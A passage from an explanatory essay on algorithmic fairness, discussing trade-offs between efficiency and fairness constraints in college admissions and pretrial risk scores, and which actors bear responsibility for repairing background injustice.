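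Suppose a college rejects ten applicants who each have an 80% chance of graduating and admits ten from the same group who each have a 50% chance. Reversing those choices would add three expected graduates without changing the number of students from each group. The college could then give two places held by advantaged students with an 80% chance to disadvantaged applicants with a 50% chance. Compared with its original choices, it would have two more disadvantaged students and still expect 2.4 more graduates.

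The theorem also covers some causal definitions of fairness, for which *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gave an earlier version of the result. One of these definitions forbids race from affecting admission through chosen routes, such as by affecting schooling and therefore test scores. In a simulation with a million applicants, the only policies that met this condition were lotteries that gave everyone the same chance.

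This is a strong argument against imposing equalized odds on a college whose only goals are these two. It does not apply to demographic parity or equal false positive rates alone, which an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy. Someone who thinks equal treatment matters in itself has a third goal that the theorem leaves out. The better policy may also be illegal, since it can require a separate cut-off for each race, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race. The theorem also does not rule out metrics in general. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes comparing each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what it would be if the college did not exist, and many efficient policies satisfy that metric.

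That proposal is close to Kasy and Abebe's question about an algorithm's effect on inequality. Both sides want to judge a rule by its consequences, and either could have used Kasy and Abebe's example of the 50 people who lose their jobs because of predictive parity. They disagree about which consequences count. This disagreement matters more in hiring than in medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same thing.

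People who judge a policy by its consequences may still not want to maximize the total benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe an imaginary city that pays for rides to court, where Black residents live farther away and so cost more to transport. The most efficient plan gets 730 more people to court and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides lowers that number to 710. Of 144 Americans offered a similar choice, only 19% chose the efficient plan, and the most popular choice was to match the city's racial makeup. The researchers also accept that someone might defend a fairness constraint on principle, for instance because using race in medicine encourages false beliefs about biological difference.

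### Who should repair the background, and by how much

A decision-maker can accept that background conditions are unjust but deny that repairing them is her job. Green criticizes research on risk scores for often placing racial disparities outside the developer's responsibility. The decision-maker's position has some merit. A county court did not segregate the housing market and cannot build schools. A small firm that tries to make up for unequal education on its own bears a cost that its competitors avoid, whereas a government can spread the cost through taxes.

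Hellman's principle concerns only the duty not to add to an injustice, which is different from a duty to repair it. A court cannot change defendants' childhoods, but it can decide how many of them to jail. Young thought that everyone who takes part in the processes behind a structural injustice shares responsibility for changing them, in proportion to factors such as their power and how much they benefit. On that view, a vendor has some responsibility, though perhaps a small share, and it might include refusing to sell a score to a court that offers no alternative to jail.

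None of these theories sets a specific cut-off. A court that considers a new crime twice as harmful as detaining someone until trial should detain people whose risk is above 50%. If the court accepts that jail does a greater wrong to people whose risk comes from injustice, it might count their detention as 1.25 or 1.5 times as harmful, which would raise their cut-off to 62.5% or 75%. Hellman, Young and Green give no reason to prefer either number. Green concedes that his approach provides no precise roadmap, and regards this as unavoidable in a political dispute. Kasy's welfare approach yields a formula, but somebody still has to decide how much more a gain to a poor person counts than a gain to a rich one.

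Green notes that a higher cut-off for Black defendants alone would in many cases violate American law, so a court might have to raise it for everyone. In the earlier example of a court with perfectly accurate risk estimates, raising the cut-off from 50% to 62.5% would free all 150 people it had detained, and 90 of them would be arrested again.
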